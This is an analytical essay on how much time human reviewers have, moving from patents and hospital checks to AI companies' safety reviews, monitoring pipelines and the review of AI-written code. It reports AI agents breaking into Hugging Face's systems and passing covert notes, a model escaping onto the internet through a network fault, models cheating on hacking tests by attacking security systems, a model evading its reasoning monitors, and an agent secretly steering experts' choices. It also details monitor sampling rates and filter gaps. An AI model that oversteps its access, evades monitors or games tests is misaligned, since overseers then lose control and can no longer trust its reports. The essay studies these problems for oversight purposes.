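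Few people will notice those 2.4 missed defects. The organisation studies its high-risk files closely and sees a low miss rate there. Its light reviews of the other files find almost nothing, which seems to confirm that those files were low-risk. Fully reviewing a random tenth of the low-risk group would take another 14 hours and check the sorting, but most such samples would contain no defects because there are only three among the 80 files.

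Evidence from hospitals is mixed. *Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 Italian units. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors compared with units that double-checked all drugs (95% interval 2.1 to 18.6). But units with no double checks did not report significantly more errors than those that checked everything. There is no obvious reason why checking some drugs would be worse than checking none, so units with selective checks may have introduced them because they already knew of many errors, or may report errors more honestly.

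Westbrook and colleagues found a more favourable result when double checks were optional. Nurses chose to do them for 26% of these doses, and the double-checked doses had fewer errors (odds ratio 0.71, interval 0.54 to 0.95). This may be because nurses are good at judging when they need help, but it may also be because careful nurses ask for more checks and would make fewer errors anyway.

Checklists also save time by reducing what a reviewer has to remember and showing which steps remain. But they make it easy to complete the simple items and skip the hard ones. In one paediatric hospital study covered by Koyama and colleagues, nurses followed 11 of the 15 double-check steps at least 90% of the time, but followed the dose-calculation step only 30% of the time. That step requires the second nurse to repeat the calculation, so it is probably where a second check could add most.

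People skip checks even in a simulation. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff identified or avoided a median of six of eight planted hazards but completed a median of only one of seven double-check items. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the reasons people skip these checks, and warns that a recorded check may not have been independent or attentive.

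A reviewer can complete a checklist item and still miss the error. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* counted 29 errors that a double check could still have stopped, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the incorrect step but didn't recognise the mistake. A longer checklist would not have helped in those cases. It might have helped in some of the others, but each added item leaves less time for the rest.

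### Giving reviewers more time

If reviewers miss defects because they are short of time, the obvious remedy is to give them more time. The closest thing to a test of this on patent examiners came in 2010, when the US patent office added two hours per application. The European office then allowed more of the secondary drug patents. However, every US examiner got the extra time at once, so no group kept the old hours for comparison.

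The Hamilton Project's *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents* (2017) summarises Frakes and Wasserman's proposal to increase examination time further, with the largest increases for examiners who have the least time. It projects from the promotion studies and does not evaluate a new increase. It also acknowledges that, on a fixed budget, more time per application means fewer decisions. The office made more than half a million decisions a year and had a backlog of about 550,000. If each application took 20% longer, the same staff would decide about 417,000 applications for every 500,000 they decided before, adding about 83,000 a year to the backlog.

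A larger backlog could undo part of the benefit. Frakes and Wasserman found that as the backlog grew, the office granted relatively more patents in fields where rejected applicants often apply again, apparently because a grant stops repeat applications. They therefore propose combining extra time with a limit of one repeat application and higher examination fees. Large companies paid $1,600 for an examination that cost the office about $4,200.

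The law professor Mark Lemley has argued that because few patents matter enough to reach court, it is cheaper to examine those few closely later than to examine every application more strictly. According to the Hamilton Project, his argument assumes that doubling examination time would reduce litigation by only 10%. Frakes and Wasserman dispute the savings and point out that bad patents can do harm without a lawsuit, for example when a company pays for a licence it doesn't need. Lemley's approach is even harder to apply to safety, because a fatal accident can't be reversed later the way a court can cancel a bad patent.

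## How much time AI companies give to safety review before release

AI companies publish rules about who reviews a new model and what evidence those reviewers see, but they rarely publish how long a review took. Outsiders learn about review times mostly from news reports with unnamed sources and, since summer 2026, from the companies' own announcements of pauses or delays.

### Who decides at OpenAI

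OpenAI tests every new frontier model before release and gives the results to its internal Safety Advisory Group. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the tests cover dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability would create an unprecedented kind of risk.

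OpenAI first runs automated tests. It decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold, and staff put the results in a Capabilities Report. The advisory group reads the report and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to get dangerous help from the model. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also reads a Safeguards Report, which covers how the harm could happen, how well the protections work and how much risk remains. The group's work is largely file review, since it judges reports by other staff. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence about the protections, or recommend stronger ones.

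OpenAI's leaders make the final decision, and they also answer for the company's revenue and launch dates. The framework commits the advisory group to recommend steps that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is sensible when two remedies work equally well, but it also gives reviewers a written reason not to request another month of tests when they are unsure the tests are worthwhile.

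OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian law and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, sets no minimum time for a review. It does set deadlines for paperwork. For example, OpenAI must publish material changes to the framework within 30 days and decide every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models. It can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.

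Under OpenAI's written rules, an unfinished review should stop a release, but the strictest of these rules apply only once somebody has found a dangerous ability. A model with High capability needs adequate protections before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. OpenAI also says it does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high. However, if the automated scores stay below the preset levels, the advisory group may conclude that the model has neither High nor Critical capability and recommend nothing further.

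Scores also depend on how hard the testers try. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Much like hurried patent examiners, testers with less time will tend to find less, and the model will look safer.

OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. A short review does less harm under this rule because doubt leads to stricter treatment, but someone still has to judge how much doubt is enough.

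In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had split up its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had disbanded the team and said that research leaders for each area of risk report to the head of safety. Giving this work to people with other duties could leave less time for it, depending on how many people and hours are involved.

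### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Policy in force during 2025 gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, based on a report on the model's capabilities. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around risk reports like the one by Bowman and colleagues. Semafor reported at the time that the company had also dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. An unfavourable review is therefore less likely to stop work when a competitor is close behind, which is also when reviewers are most likely to be rushed.

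Google DeepMind tests its models against "critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it committed not to make a model that had reached one of these levels generally available until a corporate governance body had judged the safety case adequate, so release is blocked by default.

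A model that has not reached a critical level may get much less attention. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold for each level. If a model stays below it, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular round of tests won't reach the critical level either, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). A model developed between rounds can therefore go untested for that danger. The reviewers objected that developers are actively improving some of the relevant abilities, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, because these abilities also make models more useful. An old test result may therefore not stay valid for long.

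### Six months, a week, a few days

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that testers had about six months with the model before its release. One unnamed tester told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were not discovered until two months into testing.

OpenAI's team for assessing catastrophic risks had about a week to test GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024, according to unnamed sources in a *Washington Post* report that July. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

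Sources told the *Financial Times* that testers now had days for checks that used to take months, and that some had less than a week to test o3, a model OpenAI was about to release. OpenAI responded that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

OpenAI explained the shorter testing times in its reply and did not deny them, so testing probably did become shorter. The size of the change is less certain, because the figures come from unnamed sources and measure different things. The six months for GPT-4 covers the whole period of testing, the week for GPT-4o is what one team had, and the days for o3 are what some testers had. None of the figures gives the hours of work budgeted for testing, which also depend on the number of testers, and a team of 20 could do more in a week than one person could in two months.

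The random-search model gives a rough idea of how much testers might miss when they have less time. Suppose they need two months on average to find a particular dangerous ability. They would find it 95% of the time in six months but only 11% of the time in one week. If automation made the search ten times as fast, they would find it 68% of the time in a week. To do as well in one week as in six months, they would have to search about 26 times as fast. Automation may well make the search that fast for abilities that a standard test can score, but it is much less likely to do so for dangers that no one has thought to test for.

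### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI soon had a second reason for caution. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a few days of new test results and the views of experts led it to conclude on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model. This quick review led to more caution because the company assumed the worst when it could not settle the question.

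Later that month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced several pauses, most of which affected reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reported what had restarted. Work stopped again later in September after another incident, in which a model in training exploited a network fault to get limited internet access. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the length of that stop in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary of OpenAI's November policy statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*.

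| What OpenAI stopped or delayed in 2026 | For how long | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face incident |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| Parts of Astra's development and release | Several weeks | Possible Critical cyber capability |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | The network escape of 20 September |
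| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Held back for more time | Failure to stay reliably within its authorised scope in tests |

The reason in the last row comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report of 28 September. OpenAI has since published system cards (safety reports that accompany a launch) for a later model, GPT-6.2. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, those cards cover tests of whether agents bypass explicit refusals or attack systems outside their task, behavior similar to the problem reported with GPT-6.1 Astra.

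Anthropic also slowed down after finding that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations during tests. On 31 August it announced that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

These pauses show that a company can stop expensive work when it is worried enough. But most followed an incident or an alarming result, and they mainly gave engineers time to rebuild security and monitoring. They are weak evidence that a company would give a reviewer three more weeks just to read the file. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of a working review, because the company tested the model before release, found a fault and held it back.

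The pressure to move fast continued during the pauses. On the day OpenAI announced them, its chief scientist Jakob Pachocki told reporters of an "incredible feeling of urgency" to advance and to prepare for similar progress elsewhere, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Four weeks for Astra

OpenAI began releasing Astra, under the name GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical capability and two days after confirming that the model was at that level. Preparation had started earlier than those 27 days. OpenAI had been strengthening its cyber protections since February, when it first released a model that it treated as having High cyber capability.

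OpenAI gave several reasons for judging the release acceptable. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 still got past the model's refusals, and OpenAI relies on further filters and monitoring to catch those. In another set of tests, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

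On 1 September, OpenAI said that it believed these protections were good enough for release, but that a new wave of red-teaming, in which testers attack the protections, was still under way. By 3 September, it reported that it had run new rounds of automated attacks. A bad result in those last two days could have changed the decision, but OpenAI had already told the public that the model was coming soon and was safe enough. Reversing that statement would have been much more awkward than waiting for the results before making it.

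### Checks before staff use a model

A model can do harm before any customer sees it, because OpenAI's employees may give it access to their internal messages, their code and the company's infrastructure. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process" for GPT-6 Astra, meaning that staff could not use the model until it had gone through tests of whether it behaves as intended. OpenAI has not announced how long this check takes. A blocking check can last an hour or a month, and a shorter check protects as well as a longer one only if it finds as many problems.

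The company has since extended the idea to training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability can bring behaviour that is hard to predict. By November, OpenAI was requiring a safety review before a model could advance to each new stage, but it said only that the decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. If the group is rarely consulted, the teams closest to the work could be giving many of the approvals themselves.

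OpenAI does give an exact time limit for one kind of check. Automated monitors watch models that use tools during training and evaluation, and OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

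This rule works well when time is short. Suppose 30 harmless alerts arrive in a month and the teams can clear only 20 of them in half an hour each. Ten harmless training runs stop, which costs money, but no real breach continues just because the teams ran out of time. Its weakness is the word "conclusively". A tired researcher who wants her run to continue can persuade herself after ten minutes that she has reached a conclusion, as an auditor can persuade herself that a client's explanation is good enough. The rule also does nothing about activity that the monitors never flag.

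OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a command, according to IT之家. But a model could act for an hour before anyone gives that command if the alert and the teams each take their full 30 minutes.

### What outside reviewers could see

Outside reviewers of AI companies have usually published how much time they had, but the companies rarely publish this for their own staff. The review of Google DeepMind's safety case, for example, took six people about one day a week each for three months, or roughly four months of work for one person. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the team worked from published documents.

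The safety case concerned the risk that Gemini 2.5 Pro might secretly pursue its own aims. Google DeepMind argued that a model could cause severe harm this way only if it had both an awareness of its situation and an ability to act covertly that matches the best humans. The company's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

The reviewers disputed the first step by pointing to disasters that required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In each case, a single change accepted under ordinary oversight caused the damage. The CrowdStrike failure is the stronger example because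 the reviewers had defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties, and Knight Capital's loss was below that threshold.

The reviewers also looked for the evidence behind the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Google DeepMind had labelled this evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short comparison with human employees. Evidently a part-time team with three months could find a serious gap in a published argument.

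The reviewers could not answer other questions from the published documents. They could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They had no description of the system with its tools and memory, and no access to any hazard analysis the company may have done. The safety case did not define severe harm, so they had to supply their own definition. Another three months of reading would not have helped with any of this, but Google DeepMind could probably have settled most of it in one meeting.

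METR could question Anthropic when it reviewed the company's risk reports. This let it check both whether the argument was coherent and how Anthropic had reached its conclusions, though it depended on Anthropic for the answers.

#### The embedded assessors

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can get versions of models saved during training, source code, training data and conversations with researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. METR will do two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

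Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. If they work full time, that is 24 person-months, about six times what the reviewers of the Google DeepMind case had. They will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for undermining their developers and that monitors could detect any reasoning behind such behaviour.

Apollo may not publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can also ask for confidential material to be removed from the reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and how removals affect its conclusions. These terms are reasonable for a company with secrets to protect, but readers may sometimes learn that a doubt exists without learning what it is. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds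 Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi praised the choice of assessors but argued that access limited to each project falls short of what Altman promised.

The assessors also have no power to stop a release. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI the same week the agreements became public, alleging that the company's culture puts rapid development ahead of safety. No court has tested that claim yet. If it is even partly true, a critical report may arrive too late to matter. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, it would release several more models before a four-month assessment of the first one ended.

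### Two clocks and review debt

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) proposed that AI companies publish two durations for every new generation of frontier model. Time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. Time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review, knowing beforehand what it must cover. The review would establish what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained.

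They chose "time to check" over "time to understand" because a review with fixed contents can be finished, while understanding may never be complete. The drawback is that a team can finish everything on its list and still be wrong.

Rosenbacke and colleagues worry about review debt, which a company builds up when it trains or releases a new model before it has properly assessed important doubts, incidents and changes in ability from the previous one. This backlog includes unresolved findings as well as unread files. Safety review doesn't have to be faster than development, and the researchers say there is no natural ratio of development speed to review speed at which a company loses control.

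This hypothetical example shows how the two clocks relate to review debt. Suppose a company finishes a model every three months, but its only review team takes four months to review each one. After two years, the company has finished eight models and the team has reviewed five. A second team would clear the backlog, but each review would still end a month after the company had finished the next model. If each review took only a week, there would be no backlog, but the company could still accumulate review debt by ignoring the reviewers' findings.

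The proposal would therefore also have each company announce in advance what it must complete before the next major step, such as particular tests or the review of serious incidents. This completion rule would determine when the company had to wait, while the clocks would show how much pressure the reviewers were under. A company could publish its clocks and its rule without anyone else's agreement. Making the rule binding would require a contract with outsiders, since a company that bound itself alone could fall behind its rivals.

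The main case for measuring such delays comes from the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. This took about two months even though the people involved worked inside the company and had full access. Rosenbacke and colleagues are careful not to derive a general figure for how long checking takes from a single incident seen in hindsight.

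Companies could also manipulate the clocks by starting the building clock late, stopping the checking clock early, or defining the review so narrowly that it excludes the hard questions. The proposal would therefore have an outside supervisor keep both clocks, store the raw logs, check a sample of decisions and publish any change to the counting rules. Until such a supervisor exists, the company would keep both clocks itself and disclose this, so the first published figures would be the least reliable.

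Even accurately reported review times don't measure the quality of a review. A reviewer who takes four months may spend most of it waiting for data, and a good team may find the main problem in a week. Review times would be more informative if the company also planted errors in the material and published how many the team missed.

The completion rule can be hard to apply. On the day it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which the company's monitors read. When testers told the model to evade those monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI said that these results came mostly from tests that instructed the model to hide, and that it was still investigating. If OpenAI trains the next model before finishing that investigation, the unanswered question looks like review debt.

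But the proposal lets a company complete a step by either resolving a doubt or explicitly accepting it. OpenAI could therefore write that it accepts the uncertainty about its monitors and continue without learning more. The supervisor would record the reasons, and readers could later see who accepted the risk. This record would make a problem harder to forget between one model and the next, though a company in a hurry could still accept one doubt after another.

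## More AI activity than people can review

Safety reviewers at AI companies mostly judge reports, and those reports depend on somebody having noticed what the models did. Much of the evidence is in transcripts, the full records of what people asked an AI system and what it produced and did in one session. There are far too many transcripts for people to read. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), an Apollo Research report that collects the companies' published figures, gives a figure of about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. It also describes a mathematical problem on which OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours. One person working full-time would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to read everything those agents wrote.

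Nobody had to read all that text to judge the result, because a computer could verify the proof. No comparable program can verify that an agent did nothing dangerous while it worked, so companies have other AI systems read the transcripts first and pass a few to people.

### From the agent to the reader

At Anthropic, a monitor (an AI model instructed to look for harmful or unwanted behaviour) reads transcripts after the fact and flags suspicious ones. A second automated stage removes likely false alarms and summarises the rest. Researchers then read what is left. The table gives the weekly volumes that Pistillo and colleagues take from Anthropic's reports. They estimated the top row from the flag rate of about one or two per thousand transcripts.

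| Stage | Who or what does it | Transcripts a week |
|---|---|---|
| Work on Anthropic's most-used internal platform | AI agents | 50–100 million (estimate) |
| Flagging | AI monitor | About 100,000 flagged |
| Filtering and summary | AI | About 50 passed on |
| Manual reading | People | About 50 read |

People therefore read about one flagged transcript in 2,000, and one transcript in every one or two million overall.

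Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's reporting that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding sessions went on to review, or one to ten in every 100,000. That is at least ten times Anthropic's share, but it doesn't show that OpenAI is more careful, because the two figures cover different kinds of work and the companies may count reviews differently.

Anthropic's monitors also read only a sample of activity. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of that name, lists the sampling rates. One monitor reads 25% of the more consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which models use tools. At 0.2%, a kind of misbehaviour would have to occur in about 350 sessions for the monitor to have an even chance of reading one of them. If the rate of one or two flags per thousand applies only to the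 transcripts in the sample, the true total is also larger than 100 million.

OpenAI has tried making the user the reviewer for some of its long-running models. The monitor described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) follows a whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who may resume the work after deciding that the alarm was false. This is quick, and the user knows what the agent was supposed to be doing, but the check isn't independent because the user also wants the work finished. When OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before. The replay didn't test how often users resume a session that they should have stopped.

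### What the ratio shows

People who read only one flag in 2,000 may still see every serious case the monitor caught, because most flags may be false alarms. Suppose 20 out of 100 million transcripts contain something serious, and the monitor flags 90% of those and 0.1% of the harmless ones. It raises about 100,000 flags, of which 18 are real. Reading all of them would waste a lot of time, so a filter selects 50 for people to read. A good filter could include all 18 real flags, while a bad one might include only two. The ratio of flags read to flags raised is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to judge the filter.

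The review process depends heavily on the filter, which makes 99.95% of the decisions to dismiss a flag. If the filter drops a flag, by default nobody looks and the agent's work stands.

Better reviewers can't make up for serious cases that never reach them. Suppose the monitors read 90% of all activity and flag 80% of the serious cases in it, the filter passes on 80% of those, and reviewers recognise 70% of the cases they receive. The company then catches 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 40%, of the serious cases. Even if reviewers recognised every serious case they received, the company would catch only about 58%.

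Anthropic could check its filter by having people read a random sample of the flags it drops. This would quickly expose a terrible filter but is a poor way to confirm a good one. If people read 300 dropped flags and found nothing serious, there could still be as many as about 1,000 serious cases among the week's other dropped flags (at 95% confidence). To rule out more than ten, they would need to read about 26,000, which would take ten years at 50 a week.

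### Five thousand flags at 50 a week

In an example from Pistillo and colleagues, an incident produces 5,000 flags and people can process about 50 transcripts a week. Clearing the backlog would take 100 weeks, during which the agents may keep acting and set off more flags.

The division is correct, but 50 a week is how many cases people read in ordinary weeks, after filtering, and nobody has shown that they couldn't read more. Anthropic's monitors already raise 5,000 flags about every eight hours, and the filter screens out nearly all of them. So the example works only if an incident makes the filter untrustworthy or if all 5,000 cases need human review.

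Even then, a company could assign more people. Pistillo and colleagues say in a footnote that reviewers could speed up in an emergency, but that it is unclear whether this would be enough. If each transcript takes half an hour, reviewing 5,000 takes 2,500 hours, or a week's work for 63 people. A large AI company could probably find 63 engineers, but most would be new to reviewing transcripts. In the North Carolina study of medical records, ordinary hospital reviewers found about half the harms that experienced ones did.

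Staff could also group similar cases. If the 5,000 flags fall into 40 groups of 125 and staff read five from each, they would read 200 transcripts, which takes four weeks at the usual pace. They would learn what generally happened but would usually miss an exception. If one transcript in a group is much worse than the rest, they have a 4% chance of finding it.

A company can also stop every agent involved first and review the activity afterwards, which is roughly the purpose of OpenAI's rule on pausing within 30 minutes. A 100-week backlog would be dangerous only if the agents kept running, though keeping them off until reviewers finished it would be expensive.

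### Records that people understood late

More readers help when nobody has looked at a transcript. Some of the worst delays in 2025 and 2026 came from other causes.

In the Hugging Face incident, the agents' unauthorised communication started around 8 May 2026 and OpenAI discovered the attack on 19 July, according to a timeline by the blogger Willison. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that the agents entered Hugging Face's servers on 9 July and that Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report also lists an outage that the agents caused in early July. About 72 days passed between the start of the communication and the discovery, and the outage was an extra reason to investigate.

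These dates show when the agents acted, not when a person first saw a sign of it. The evidence for when someone first saw a sign is the two-month delay that Rosenbacke and colleagues described between seeing the traffic and understanding it. If engineers did see some of it in May, someone read the record within weeks and judged it to be minor. More time with the same traffic might have helped, but perhaps less than knowing what the agents were doing elsewhere. As with the disaster inquiries, hindsight may make the warning look clearer than it was, since the engineers probably also saw plenty of strange traffic that came to nothing.

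Anthropic was similarly slow to notice that its models had reached real organisations' systems during tests. A letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, says that the earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. The letter is hostile, but its dates come from Anthropic's reply to earlier questions. Apparently the transcripts were available all along, but Anthropic had lacked a reason to read them.

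#### Eleven months without a filter

The longest of these gaps was in a channel that Anthropic's contractors use to talk to its models and give feedback on them. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run there, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. The system also kept no log of flags from the channel, so nothing reached a reviewer.

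After Anthropic learned of the gap, it had its model Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed into the channel. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 of the other 440 came from exercises in which people tested the models with harmful requests. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

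People therefore read 92 transcripts to clear 11 months of traffic. No other method was practical, but the result is reassuring only if the model missed few harmful conversations. If Claude Sonnet 5 had overlooked half of them, the 62 transcripts could have looked just as harmless. Anthropic concluded that it probably has other problems of this kind that it doesn't know about.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February while the gap was open, listed real-time filters among the protections on its stronger models and rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". In August, Anthropic corrected that rating to low and said the earlier report had not considered the contractor channel as a source of risk. A reviewer could have spent a month reading the February report without finding the defect, because finding it required asking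 which traffic the filters didn't cover and having someone check.

Before publishing the August report, Anthropic gave another model, Mythos 5, access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it check whether part of the draft misrepresented or omitted anything. According to The Next Web, this took 24 minutes. The review called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports", pointed to repeated failures of a mechanism that the report relied on, and objected to the complete removal of one incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time, but published anyway. Using a model solved the shortage of reading time, but people had run out of time to act on its findings.

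### Code that people approve without comment

The best data on how people review AI output come from software development. By November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Programmers submit each change as a pull request, which colleagues can comment on, reject or approve before it becomes part of the shared program.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within a year. They reached that target in the tenth month.

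| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but the number of silent approvals, in which the reviewer writes nothing, doubled.

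For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. Based on the percentages above, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, so people were doing more careful reviewing than before. But the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. A silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the code, since good code may need no comment, but the code would have had to improve a lot to explain the whole change.

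#### Why steady revert rates don't settle quality

None of this produced an obvious fall in quality. Programmers often undo a change that causes trouble by submitting another change, called a revert. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was also no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the code than to submit a new feature.

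He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but rightly claim no more, because a revert happens only after somebody notices a fault. Suppose 4% of changes used to be faulty and people noticed half of the faults within a few weeks, giving a revert rate of 2%. If 8% are now faulty but people notice only a quarter of the faults in that time, because fewer of them know the code, the rate is still 2%. Slow damage, such as code that nobody can maintain or a security hole nobody has used yet, may never lead to a revert.

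The merge rate is even weaker evidence, because lenient reviewers merge more. The company also applied the "created by AI" label itself, and may have applied it more often to safe changes. The study covers one firm that was enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on what developers could spend on it, so He and colleagues treat the gain in output as an upper bound for the industry.

Evidence from other projects is mixed on how closely people check AI-written code. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month, and drew about 9% more human comments. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster than human ones, although those from four of the five agents drew more comments. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most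 open-source pull requests co-written by a human and an AI received no explicit review before people closed them. Developers may give agents the simplest work, which could partly explain the faster merging.

In AI developers' own public code, pull requests with signs of AI use are slightly less likely to be reviewed by another person. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, where another person reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate for those with such signs was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the data by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people account for most of it.

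Automated review hasn't removed the load on people. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 developers said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no sign that teams using AI reviewers avoid the volume problem, though its interviews suggest that teams often adopt AI reviewers because they are already overloaded. An automated reviewer may also create more work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that pull requests from people rose substantially in the first month after a project adopted one.

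Companies have a strong reason to take people out of this process. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic estimate that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If that is right, an infinitely fast model would shorten a session by only about 20%, while removing the waits would shorten it by about 80%.

### Approving what an AI recommends

Keeping a person in the process may add little if she approves whatever the AI suggests. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which Anthropic researchers studied experts' judgements about research. Each participant had an AI agent that the researchers had secretly assigned to favour one option, and participants chose that option 86% of the time.

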